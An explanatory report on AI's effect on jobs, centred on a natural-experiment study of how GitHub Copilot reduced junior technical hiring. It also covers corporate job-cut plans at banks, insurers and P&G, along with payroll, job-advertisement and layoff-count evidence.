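Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a much smaller cut and quickly reversed it. In July 2025, the bank said it would eliminate 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system that answered phone calls. It said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted it still needed the jobs, and let the affected staff keep them.

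The bank's own figures should have raised doubts. A fall of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 jobs, which would fill a 37.5-hour week only if each call took around 50 minutes. If calls took ten minutes on average, the fall would have saved about nine jobs, even if no other calls had replaced them. The bank needed to forecast how many calls people would still have to answer, and the number its AI system had taken was a poor guide to that.

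More recent evidence of rehiring is thin. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (November 2026) names Klarna and Ford as companies taking workers back after AI fell short. But Klarna had changed course a year and a half earlier, and Ford's rehiring was in quality control, not customer support. Uber and Block both cut customer service jobs in the second half of 2026.

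A company that rehires staff may still have saved work by using AI. In the example of 100 support workers, a company that trusted its 60% resolution rate would cut 60 jobs and then have to refill 30 of them. It would still employ 30 fewer people than before, but it would have paid severance and recruitment costs that it could have avoided by cutting more slowly.

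## GitHub Copilot at 5,414 firms: fewer junior hires, no extra layoffs

Klarna and Uber both slowed hiring to limit their headcount, but nobody can observe how many people either company would have hired without AI. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) estimates this for 5,414 firms that already used GitHub. It finds that adopting GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, reduced technical hiring by about 29%, with no clear rise in departures. Most of the fall in hiring was in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code.

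On average, the firms had 8,284 employees in September 2022 and were 47 years old. Together they employ 45 million people, including 38% of the programming workforce in the United States. Raymond and Dillon linked GitHub's sales records to job histories from Revelio Labs, a data company that relies mainly on LinkedIn profiles. Their data run from January 2021 to June 2025. In those years, Copilot mostly answered questions in a chat window and suggested code as developers typed.

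The sales records show which firms bought Copilot and when, which larger studies often have to infer. For example, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) covers more than 280,000 firms but identifies adopters by analysing text.

### Why comparing adopters with non-adopters misleads

Firms that bought Copilot were already larger and hiring faster than those that didn't. They had 10,754 employees on average, against 4,218 at the others. Before the launch, their monthly hires came to 2.8% of headcount, against 2.15%. They had also hired especially fast in 2021, so their hiring had more room to fall when technical hiring slowed.

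That slowdown began as interest rates rose in March 2022, ten months before GitHub launched Copilot for large companies. It also affected firms that never bought Copilot, where the monthly technical hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024.

A simple comparison can therefore support opposite conclusions. Raymond and Dillon compared eventual adopters with non-adopters before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Adopters' technical hiring fell by about 10% relative to non-adopters, which suggests that AI was replacing people, but their technical headcount rose by about 7%, which suggests that it was creating jobs. The hiring boom of 2021 can produce both results, because it left adopters with more staff and an unusually high hiring rate that later fell.

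Mar Carpanelli, co-author of another study of Copilot, says in Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills* that adopters have been hiring more engineers. But adopters already hired at a higher rate before they could buy Copilot, so this doesn't show that Copilot caused the hiring.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

All the firms in the study already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for storing, reviewing and releasing code. About once a year, each firm's purchasing staff meet GitHub's salespeople to review the contract. A large firm usually needs its lawyers and security staff to approve new software, and the review already brings these people together. A firm that buys Copilot at another time has to arrange the meeting and approvals separately.

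GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale to large companies in January 2023. Suppose one firm had its review that February and a similar firm had its review in November. Between those months, only the February firm had a convenient opportunity to buy Copilot, for reasons unrelated to how many engineers either firm wanted. Any difference that emerges in their hiring during that time is evidence of Copilot's effect.

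Reaching a review raised the share of firms with Copilot by 8.6 percentage points after six months and 19.3 points after twelve. In each month before the review, about 4% of the firms still without Copilot adopted it. The rate jumped only in the review month, so upcoming reviews don't appear to have prompted firms to buy early.

Firms with early reviews and firms with late reviews had similar industries, hiring rates and shares of junior staff. They differed in size because GitHub's salespeople had originally pursued the largest accounts early in the calendar year.

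### From a 7% fall to a 29% fall

A year after the review, monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower at reviewed firms than at firms still awaiting review, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 14%. This average includes firms that would have made the same decision about Copilot without the review.

About 20 out of every 100 reviewed firms have Copilot after a year only because their review came when it did. The other 80 would have made the same choice anyway, since some had already bought it and some still didn't want it. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, it didn't change hiring at those 80 firms. The 20 then account for the whole decline, so their hiring must have fallen by about five times the average for all 100.

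The 29% comes from quarterly data, in which the average fall is 7.0% and the review induced 21.5% of firms to adopt. Raymond and Dillon do the division in logarithms:

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340, which is a fall of 29%

This means a firm that used to make 55 technical hires a quarter now makes 39. The monthly figures, 7.6% and 19.3 points, work out to a 34% fall.

The division also magnifies any error nearly fivefold. The confidence interval for the 29% runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the quarterly estimate is consistent with Copilot having no effect on total technical hiring. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon reported a fall of 36%, with an interval of 3% to 65%. Most of the change since then comes from switching to a quarterly headline figure.

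The overall decline in hiring also went from about 55 to 39, which is easy to confuse with the paper's estimate of Copilot's effect. Average technical hiring across all the firms fell from 55.3 a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, but Copilot did not cause the whole decline. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of it to Copilot if they apply the average effect of a review to every firm, and 19% if they count only the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. The share rises to 51% if every adopter reacted as strongly as those firms did. About half of the decline would still have other causes, which may include higher interest rates, a correction of earlier overhiring and changes in how the United States taxes software development.

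### What must hold for the estimate to be valid

The method assumes that, without Copilot, hiring would have followed the same trend at firms with early and late reviews. It also assumes that firms did not change their hiring because a review was approaching, and that no review delayed adoption. Finally, it assumes that the effect depends on whether a firm has Copilot, not on how long it has had it.

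The scaling depends most on the assumption that reviews affect hiring only through Copilot. If GitHub's salespeople persuaded some managers that they would soon need fewer programmers, those firms might have cut hiring without buying Copilot, which would make the 29% too high.

Contract reviews may coincide with annual budgeting, when firms reset their hiring plans. To test whether this explains the results, Raymond and Dillon moved each review date a year earlier, when firms couldn't yet buy the product. They found no significant effect on hiring or departures, but the test covers only two quarters after the false date. At that point, technical hiring was 3% lower, compared with 5% lower two quarters after the real reviews. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, so budgeting could still explain part of the decline.

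Other tests are more reassuring. Accountants have little use for a coding assistant, but a general hiring freeze would affect them. A year after the review, firms were hiring about 4% more accountants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In July, Raymond and Dillon also reported almost no change for financial analysts. Allowing for separate hiring trends by firm size and industry barely changed the main estimates.

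The choice of comparison firms is another possible weakness. For a firm reviewed in 2023, the twelfth month after review falls in 2024, when the only firms left for comparison are those first reviewed after 2023. The average firm had a review every 12 months, so these firms were probably on unusual schedules. If their hiring held up better for reasons unrelated to Copilot, the estimate overstates Copilot's effect.

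### Slower hiring instead of layoffs

The table converts the quarterly estimates, measured four quarters after the review, into percentages.

| Outcome | Average effect of a review | Implied effect of adopting Copilot | 95% interval for adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical hires | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Technical departures | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
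| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon reasonably conclude that firms adjusted through hiring, but the evidence on departures is less precise than it sounds. In the monthly data, a review raised departures by an estimated 2.9%, and the interval excludes an increase above about 12%. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, even a large increase in departures remains possible.

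Departures also include both layoffs and resignations, so the study doesn't measure layoffs directly. If fewer people resigned because other firms had stopped hiring, layoffs could have risen without changing total departures.

Slower hiring takes time to affect the size of a team. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means about 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 a year, equal to 2% of the technical staff. The measured fall in technical headcount was 1.6%, too small to distinguish from zero. Scaled up in the same way as hiring, it would be about 8% at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. A firm could maintain its output with 8% fewer technical workers if productivity rose by about 9%.

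Ordinary turnover lets firms make such changes without dismissing anyone. Before Copilot, the average firm each month hired the equivalent of 2.55% of its headcount and lost 1.92%. If hiring fell by 29%, to 1.81%, the workforce would slowly shrink instead of growing. The firm would also keep people it had already paid to recruit and train.

Job advertisements fit this account. A year after the review, firms had about 14% fewer technical jobs open, although the estimate is imprecise. Each job took no longer to fill, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and weren't simply struggling to find candidates.

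Copilot's effect resembles that of robots in Germany, which mainly reduced opportunities for young people entering work, according to research cited by Raymond and Dillon. They also cite research in which industrial automation in the Netherlands displaced existing workers. Even when existing engineers keep their jobs, they may still lose bargaining power because other firms are hiring fewer people.

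### Which technical jobs firms stopped filling

To find out where hiring fell, Raymond and Dillon estimated how much coding each job involved. They gave an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LinkedIn job descriptions without the job titles, for positions that began between 2018 and 2022, and had it estimate the share of the work that consisted of writing, testing, explaining or correcting code. Software engineers scored 47%, application developers 36%, data engineers 33% and quality assurance engineers 22%. The other four technical roles ranged from 19% for infrastructure engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products.

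Hiring fell in junior jobs that involved a lot of coding, but neither seniority nor the amount of coding predicted the fall on its own. After a review, junior hiring in the four code-intensive roles fell by about 16% relative to junior hiring in the other four, with an interval of roughly 7% to 25%.

This is stronger evidence than the 29% because the interval excludes zero. A general budget cut is also a less likely explanation, since it should have affected junior hiring in both groups of jobs. The pattern is consistent with payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

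Adopting Copilot reduced firms' hiring of junior software engineers by an estimated 40%. "Junior" includes interns and trainees, but the average junior software engineer had earned a bachelor's degree 4.8 years before starting the job.

Raymond and Dillon also estimate that adoption lowered the code-intensive share of junior technical hires from 72% to 52%, but they give no confidence interval for this. Their coefficients imply that junior hiring fell by about 39% in the code-intensive roles and rose by about 40% in the others, though they don't regard the rise as a clear change. Without that rise, the share would have fallen only to about 61%.

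Among experienced software engineers, firms hired about as many people but chose more qualified ones. New hires after a review had held their bachelor's degree for 1.3 years longer, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while the number of posts firms filled with their own staff did not change significantly.

The direction of this change is plausible, but the true average effect is probably smaller than 1.3 years. These figures are averages over all reviewed firms, so if only the firms induced to adopt had changed their standards, their experienced hires would have needed almost seven more years of experience, on top of an average of 8.7. The degree year is also missing for about half of the jobs in the data.

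Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms moved hiring to India, their main offshore location for engineering. Technical hiring there fell by about 6% after a review, compared with 3% in firms' home countries. But the interval for India runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of 36%, so a substantial shift in either direction is possible.

### Why novices can gain most and still lose jobs

Experiments often find that novices gain most from AI on individual tasks, which might seem a reason to hire more of them. Raymond and Dillon explain the opposite result with a formula for the number of workers a firm needs in each kind of job:

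workers needed = total tasks × share of tasks given to that job / tasks completed per worker

Copilot can affect all three terms. Cheaper software may lead a firm to take on more projects, which raises the total number of tasks (scale of production). The firm may also move tasks from one group to another (division of tasks). Each worker may complete more tasks (productivity), unless checking the AI's code takes up the time saved. The study measures only the combined effect on employment and hiring.

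Suppose five junior and five experienced engineers each complete ten tasks a month. With AI, juniors complete 40% more and experienced engineers 10% more. If the firm still needs 50 tasks from each group, it needs 3.6 juniors and 4.5 experienced engineers. When the amount of work for each group stays the same, the group with the larger productivity gain loses more jobs.

If the experienced engineers use the time they save to take over five of the juniors' tasks, the firm still needs all five experienced engineers to do their 55 tasks, but only 3.2 juniors to do the remaining 45. This matches the study, in which junior hiring falls and experienced hiring holds roughly steady. The firm would need 70 tasks for the juniors to keep all five busy.

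Tasks probably move this way because firms can separate junior coding work from the rest of a job. A manager can specify a small piece of code, hand it to someone and check the result. Experienced engineers also write code, but they design systems, judge what the business needs and coordinate with other teams too. A coding assistant can replace much of the work a junior does for them, but less of their own work.

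A firm that stops hiring juniors may have fewer experienced engineers to promote later. Frank Nagle, quoted by MIT Sloan, calls replacing junior staff with AI to cut costs a "profound strategic error", and argues that AI can help juniors learn faster. That depends on how they use it. In a randomised trial of 52 developers, Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) found that AI lowered scores on a comprehension test, except among those who asked it for explanations instead of having it do the work. A single employer may doubt that training juniors is worth the cost, since juniors can leave once they are experienced.

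### Copilot's price was too low to explain the fall

Copilot already cost $19 or $39 per seat per month during the study. GitHub (2022) launched the business version at $19, and the $39 version followed in February 2024, according to GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023). A year's licence therefore had a list price of $228 or $468. For an engineer with a loaded cost of $200,000, *k* is about 0.1% or 0.2%. Even the $39 version pays for itself if it saves about six minutes in a 40-hour week.

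At list price, licences for all 823 technical workers at the average firm would cost $188,000 to $385,000 a year, about as much as one or two engineers. Hiring 16 fewer people a quarter means 64 fewer people after a year. Even at $100,000 each, employing those 64 would cost $6.4 million a year, at least 16 times as much as the licences.

A fixed budget for staff and AI can't explain a fall of this size. Spending on data centres can't either, unless it happened to follow the dates of GitHub's contract reviews. The remaining explanation is that firms thought they could manage with fewer new programmers. They may have been wrong, because managers plan hiring in advance and may have counted on productivity gains that never came. The study can't separate expected gains from those that had already happened.

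### Limits of the study

The results apply most directly to large, established firms that waited for a contract review before adopting Copilot. Firms that rushed to buy it may have responded differently. Small or young companies may have too, because they can reorganise more quickly and may use cheaper software development to expand.

The study does not estimate the effect on employment across the economy. A graduate these firms don't hire may find a job at a smaller company or in another technical role. But adopters may also take business from competitors, which would then employ fewer people.

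Dillon works for Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Raymond has received a Microsoft Research fellowship. Evidence that Copilot saves labour could attract customers, but lost junior jobs could also attract criticism, so it isn't clear which result would suit Microsoft. But other researchers would need GitHub's private sales records to repeat the analysis.

The data also end before agents became common at large companies. Anthropic and Cursor introduced enterprise versions of their coding agents in August and October 2025, after the study period. Agents can complete longer tasks than the Copilot of 2023, so they may reduce hiring further or affect more experienced engineers. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) found that Microsoft engineers who adopted command-line agents completed about 24% more code changes. However, *Artificial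 Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found at 718 firms that gains in coding did not fully carry through to software output or employment.

Agents have also made Copilot more expensive for heavy users, who now pay GitHub for tokens on top of the seat price. The $20,000 a year in the example of ten engineers is more than 40 times the price of the more expensive Copilot licence. A firm that spends that much may hire fewer people just to stay within its budget, a pressure that hardly existed during the study.

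## Which roles come under the most pressure

GitHub Copilot reduced hiring mainly in junior jobs that are mostly coding, and hardly at all in other technical jobs. Similar differences appear outside software. The pressure on a role depends on several features of the work and on how much the people who do it cost to employ.

### Features that expose a role

The possible productivity gain depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI takes over a share *s* of the hours in a job, each remaining worker can cover 1/(1 − *s*) times as much work, so the productivity gain, *g*, is *s*/(1 − *s*). A tool that removes 20% of the hours gives a gain of 25%, and one that removes half of them doubles output per worker. If output stays fixed, the company can cut a share *s* of the jobs. Time spent checking the AI's work reduces *s*.

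The pressure on a role also depends on whether a manager can count its output. A team that processes invoices either keeps up after a cut or builds a backlog within weeks. Nobody can count a middle manager's output in the same way, so a company that removes one may take a year to learn what it has lost.

Expensive mistakes limit the use of AI. Suppose a person translates a page for $60, while AI with a quick check costs $10 but makes a serious mistake on 2% of pages that the person would have avoided. If each mistake costs $500 to fix, mistakes add an average of $10 a page, and AI is still cheaper at $20. In a contract, where a mistake might cost $5,000, they add $100 a page, which brings AI to $110 and makes the person cheaper. The two methods cost the same when a mistake costs $2,500.

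High turnover makes a role easier to shrink without layoffs. If 30% of a team leaves each year and the company replaces no one, the team is 20% smaller in under eight months. At 5% a year, the same reduction takes more than four years, so a company that wants to cut faster has to lay people off.

Finally, roles come under pressure when their work has little connection to revenue growth. A company that can process invoices at half the cost has no reason to process more of them, but if product features become cheaper to build, it may well want more of those, provided customers will pay for them.

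The table applies these features to eight roles. The ratings are rough judgements, and turnover in particular varies by country and employer.

| Role | Tasks AI can do | Counting output | Cost of errors | Turnover | Link to revenue growth | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | many | easy | mostly low | high | weak | very high |
| Back-office processors | many | easy | low to high | often high | weak | high |
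| Writers and translators | many | easy | low to high | high for freelancers | weak to moderate | high |
| Junior programmers | many | moderate | low if someone reviews the code | moderate | moderate | high, mainly on hiring |
| Manual testers | many | easy | high if a fault gets through | moderate | weak | high |
| Recruiters | some | easy | moderate | high | depends on hiring | high when hiring falls |
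| Middle managers | some | hard | high | low | indirect | moderate |
| Senior engineers | some to many | hard | high | low to moderate | strong | lower |

Recruiters can lose their jobs because AI affects other people's work. Suppose a company with ten recruiters cuts its hiring by 29%, the estimated effect of Copilot on technical hiring. It then needs about seven recruiters, even if none of them uses AI. If AI also lets each recruiter fill 25% more posts, the company needs fewer than six.

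Middle managers are in a similar position. A company with 1,000 staff and one manager for every ten has 100 managers. If it cuts the staff to 800, it needs 80 managers, or only 53 if it also raises the size of each team to 15. In the second case, it has cut managers by 47% and staff by 20%, although AI has done none of the managers' work. Uber's cuts in September also removed a larger share of managers (20%) than of the staff as a whole (10%).

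The clearest evidence for writers and translators comes from freelance work. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) review studies of online labour markets and report that generative AI generally reduced demand or earnings for tasks such as writing and translation. Freelancers can lose work faster and less visibly than employees, because a client who stops ordering translations pays no severance and announces no job cuts.

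Alan Cohen, the RationalFX analyst who argued that layoffs were indirectly funding AI, told LeadDev that large technology companies were finding the money in areas that included middle management, older product teams, manual testing, content moderation, support and routine engineering maintenance. His list matches much of the table, but he did not say how many jobs each group had lost.

### How pay changes the sum

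To cover an AI bill of $18,000 a year, an engineer with a loaded cost of $350,000 has to become about 5% more productive. A clerk with a loaded cost of $60,000 has to become 30% more productive, because the same bill is a larger share of the clerk's cost.

| | Engineer | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded cost | $350,000 | $60,000 |
| Yearly AI bill | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Break-even gain (*k*) | 5.1% | 30% |
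| Change in unit cost if *g* is 25% | −16% | +4% |
| Team of ten on a fixed budget | 9.5 | 7.7 |

A 25% productivity gain is worth far more than the AI costs for an engineer, but less than it costs for a clerk. On a fixed budget, the same AI spending displaces nearly five times as many clerks as engineers. A sensible company would not give each clerk an $18,000 AI assistant unless it expected to need far fewer clerks. If the AI bill for ten workers stayed at $180,000 however many of them remained, the company would have to cut three clerks' jobs to recover it, but only half an engineer's job.

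However, the $18,000 figure reflects heavy use of coding agents, and clerical work can need far fewer tokens. Suppose a clerk handles 150 invoices a day, or 37,500 a year, so the clerk costs $1.60 per invoice. A model might read 5,000 tokens and write 500 for each one. At the current prices of Claude Fable 5.2, that costs 6 cents per invoice, or $2,250 a year, and *k* is under 4%. A cheaper model would probably do the job too.

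At that price, a clerk's checking costs far more than the tokens. The company pays 6 cents instead of $1.60 if the AI handles an invoice without help, but 86 cents if a clerk still spends half the usual time checking it. Low pay therefore protects workers from expensive AI assistants that need constant supervision, but not much from cheap software that can finish a task alone.

The difference is larger in countries where pay is lower. For a back-office worker with a loaded cost of $20,000, an $18,000 assistant would have to raise output by 90% to break even, and the $2,250 invoice system by 11%.

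### Procter & Gamble's factories and warehouses

Some of the largest plans outside the technology industry concern routine work of this kind. On November 19, 2026, Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Tide and Pampers, told investors that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, which cover manufacturing and logistics, by 2030. Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026) reports that the target includes contractors and that Luc Reynaert, the executive in charge, expects productivity savings of $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly from the job cuts.

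P&G had 52,000 employees in these areas across 35 countries, according to an earlier company filing cited in trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). The target would then mean 10,400 to 15,600 fewer jobs, or more if the 52,000 excludes contractors. Dividing $1.8 billion by that range gives $115,000 to $173,000 per job, which is probably well above the average cost of a factory or warehouse worker across 35 countries. Much of the saving must therefore come from other changes. The cuts are part of a wider programme that P&G expects to save up to $10 billion over four financial years, according to Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026).

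P&G has confirmed the target, but AI's part in it is less certain. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that P&G named AI among its reasons. Reynaert's reported remarks were about automation in general, under a supply-chain programme that is several years old. Automating a warehouse usually means buying robots, conveyors and control systems, which count as capital expenditure rather than token costs. Wang and colleagues find that transport and warehousing are among the sectors least exposed to generative AI. The plan is probably better evidence about industrial automation than about the tools that Uber and Block use.

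P&G had already said in 2025 that it would cut 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs over two years, about 15% of that workforce, CBS News reported. The plan involved broader roles and smaller teams, with some help from digitisation and automation. But P&G also said it would drop some product categories and brands in individual markets, which removes work without any productivity gain.

### Standard Chartered's back offices

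Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, plans to cut about 15% of its corporate-function jobs by 2030. Chief executive Bill Winters announced the plan at an investor day in Hong Kong. Human Resources Director's *Standard Chartered axes nearly 8,000 jobs in sweeping AI overhaul* names human resources, risk and compliance as the main areas. The bank gave the cut as a percentage, and FStech's *Standard Chartered to cut 7,800 roles as AI expands* attributes the figure of more than 7,000 jobs to a Reuters calculation based on more than 52,000 support staff (15% of 52,000 is 7,800).

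Winters denied that the bank was cutting costs. He said it was in some cases replacing what he called "lower-value human capital" with financial and investment capital, according to BOL News' *Standard Chartered to cut 7,000 jobs as AI reshapes operations*. The distinction makes little difference to the staff who leave. The bank announced the cuts as part of a strategy to raise its return on tangible equity, a measure of profit relative to shareholders' capital, to about 18% by 2030. Spending less on salaries would help it reach that target.

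AI has a clearer role at Standard Chartered than at P&G. Compliance and human resources staff spend much of their time reading documents and entering or comparing information, which language models do well. In City AM's *Standard Chartered bets on AI as it cuts ‘lower value human capital’*, Winters still described AI as an "enabler" of a wider effort to automate the bank's core systems. The article also reports that the bank's centres in India, Malaysia and Poland are likely to be affected. If pay there is well below London levels, giving each worker an expensive AI assistant would make little sense, and the savings would have to come from systems that complete whole processes.

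Errors are riskier in this work than in most clerical jobs. A model that wrongly clears a suspicious payment can expose a bank to a large fine, which is probably one reason the timetable is long.

### Can attrition deliver these cuts?

A target of 20% to 30% over four years sounds severe, but it amounts to a fall of 5.4% to 8.5% a year:

| Plan | Total cut | Period | Cut per year |
|---|---|---|---|
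| Standard Chartered, corporate functions | 15% | 4 years | 4.0% |
| P&G, product supply, low end | 20% | 4 years | 5.4% |
| P&G, office staff (2025 plan) | 15% | 2 years | 7.8% |
| P&G, product supply, high end | 30% | 4 years | 8.5% |

Normal attrition is often higher. Klarna lost about 19% of its staff a year while it shrank, and the average firm in the Copilot study lost about 21% a year before it could buy Copilot, although that figure includes some layoffs. Factory workers at a long-established company probably leave less often. If P&G loses 10% of its product-supply employees a year, about 5,200 will leave in the first year, which is more than the 2,800 to 4,400 the plan requires. P&G could then meet its target without layoffs and still hire 800 to 2,400 people.

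But P&G's hiring would drop by 54% to 85%, so much of the burden would fall on people who might have applied for those jobs. Staff also may not leave from the sites where the company plans to cut jobs. If P&G automates one plant completely, resignations at another plant help only if people can move between them. The average attrition rate shows that layoffs are avoidable in principle, but some sites may still have them.

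### Allstate and Allianz

Allstate, a large American home and car insurer, has also linked job cuts to AI, but its programme is much less clear. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relies on a remark by Andy Challenger, whose firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counts announced layoffs. Human Resources Director also reports that Allstate cited AI as a factor. Neither account is a company statement, and the number and type of jobs remain uncertain. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) says American insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, the most in any month on record. If that total includes Allstate's cuts, it is the upper limit on their number.

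Allstate does have AI that could replace some service work. Chief executive Tom Wilson said in November that its system, ALLIE, had expanded to handle millions of service calls, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Allstate's AI assistant ALLIE is scaling to millions of calls* (2026). As at Salesforce, we can't tell from the number of calls how many of them staff would otherwise have answered. Wilson also plans to release a personal assistant for customers in early 2027. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Allstate's AI Ecosystem to Include a Personal Agentic Assistant for Customers* that Wilson presented it as a way to win customers who prefer dealing with a machine.

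Claims work may be harder to reduce than telephone service. In August, Allstate (2026) announced a new training campus for its 23,000 claims professionals, which suggests it still expects to need many of them. But in 2020, without generative AI, Allstate cut about 3,800 jobs, mainly in claims, sales, service and support, to keep its car insurance prices competitive, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate To Cut 3,800 Jobs Amid 3Q Restructuring* reported. The same roles can come under pressure whenever an insurer needs to lower its costs.

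Allianz Partners, the travel insurance division of the German insurer Allianz, is a better-documented case in insurance. Its chief executive, Tomas Kunzmann, confirmed in July that it would cut up to 1,800 jobs because of its growing use of AI, according to Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026). Travel insurers handle many small, similar claims, such as those for delayed flights, so the work is easy to count and a mistake usually costs little.

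### Young workers in payroll data

Payroll records show where employment has already changed, rather than where executives expect to need fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare employment by workers' age and their occupation's exposure to AI. In the August 2025 version of their paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% in relative terms since companies began to adopt generative AI. The November 2025 revision raised this to 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

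A relative fall of 16% can partly reflect growth in other jobs, so it does not mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs. For example, if employment fell by 6% in exposed jobs and rose by 12% in the others, the ratio between them would drop to 0.84 of its earlier level (0.94/1.12), a relative fall of 16%.

The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, and were smaller or absent where they use it as an aid. Pay changed much less than employment, which is consistent with companies leaving junior posts unfilled but not cutting current employees' salaries.

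The main dispute is about timing, because technical hiring was already slowing after the 2021 boom and the rise in interest rates, before ChatGPT came out. A hiring freeze hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job. Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet, who argue that such broad economic forces may explain the fall in entry-level hiring.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer part of this objection by comparing workers within the same firm. If higher interest rates lead a company to cut all its hiring by 10%, hiring for exposed and unexposed jobs falls equally, so the comparison removes the effect. The result also holds when they leave out technology firms. But the method can't remove a shock that affects only certain jobs within a company. A bank that had hired too many graduate programmers in 2021 would later have hired fewer of them even without AI, while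 hiring as many branch staff as before.

The Copilot study is less open to this objection because it relies on the timing of contract reviews. It finds the fall in much the same group, junior staff in code-intensive jobs. AI is therefore likely to be one cause of the decline among young workers, but it is still unclear how much of the 16% it explains.

### Job advertisements and seniority

Companies can also change what a job involves without reducing the number of people who do it. Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in online job advertisements in the United States from January 2021 to June 2025. They sampled 9.4 million of more than 188 million advertisements, across occupations, industries and levels of seniority. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and assess whether current AI tools could greatly reduce the time each task takes without lowering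 the quality of the work. An advertisement's exposure depends on how many of its tasks meet this standard.

Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, which Wang and colleagues call reallocation, or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise, which they call redesign. Suppose half of all advertisements are for analysts, with an exposure of 60%, and half are for technicians, with 20%. The average is 40%. Later, analysts make up 40% of advertisements and their exposure has dropped to 50%, so the average is 32%. The change in the mix alone would have lowered the average by 4 points, and the change in the analysts' tasks alone by 5. These add up to 9 points, one more than the actual fall, because the redesign now applies to fewer advertisements. An interaction term accounts for this overlap.

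In the real data, reallocation accounts for 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, redesign for 39.5% and the interaction between the two for 8.5%. A study that counted only the jobs in each occupation would miss a large part of the change. The decline was concentrated in highly exposed occupations. Finance and insurance, professional services and information had the highest exposure, which makes the plans at Standard Chartered and Allianz less surprising.

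This method breaks a change into parts but does not show that AI caused it. Average exposure stopped rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so something else must have ended the rise. The two effects turned negative only around the third quarter of 2023, when companies could first buy business versions of these tools. That timing is consistent with AI as the cause, but technical hiring was also slowing then. Employers may also reword a job advertisement without changing the work.

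Wang and colleagues find that senior jobs are more exposed than junior ones on average and changed earlier, which seems at first to contradict the payroll evidence. Reallocation accounts for about 71% of the change among senior job advertisements. Among junior ones, reallocation, redesign and the interaction between them all contribute to the change.

But exposure measures the content of advertised jobs, and it can fall while the number of jobs rises. A company might advertise for fewer senior financial analysts and more senior plant engineers, which would lower average exposure without reducing senior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger, who track employment, found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with other firms, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment kept growing.

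As in software, AI may take over much of a junior's work but less of a senior's. A junior who mainly wrote first drafts then has less to do, unless the employer adds new tasks to the job. The redesign of jobs seen in the advertisements suggests that some employers are doing this, and graduates who get these jobs may need skills that people used to learn only after a year or two at work.

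## What job-cut counts and company surveys show

The most widely quoted figure for American jobs lost to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work. Each month it counts the job cuts that employers announce and notes the reasons they give. Between January and November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of all announced cuts. Yet most studies that compare occupations find no clear effect of AI on employment. These findings can both be right, because the AI-attributed cuts are tiny next to the US labour market and the employment data are too imprecise to rule out losses many times larger.

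### The count through November 2026

Employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, 28% of the month's total and up from 1,265 in October, Human Resources Director reports. So far this year, they have attributed 2.6 times as many cuts to AI as in the same months of 2025. Challenger began tracking AI as a reason for cuts in 2023, and two-thirds of the AI-attributed cuts it has recorded came in 2026.

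Total announced cuts fell 41% over the same period, from 1,170,821 to 692,510, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2025 total was unusually high because of government cuts, which reached 279,445 in the first quarter alone, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026). Blumenfeld, who writes the firm's monthly reports, notes that government cuts have since dropped 92%. Excluding government cuts, the total fell about 23%.

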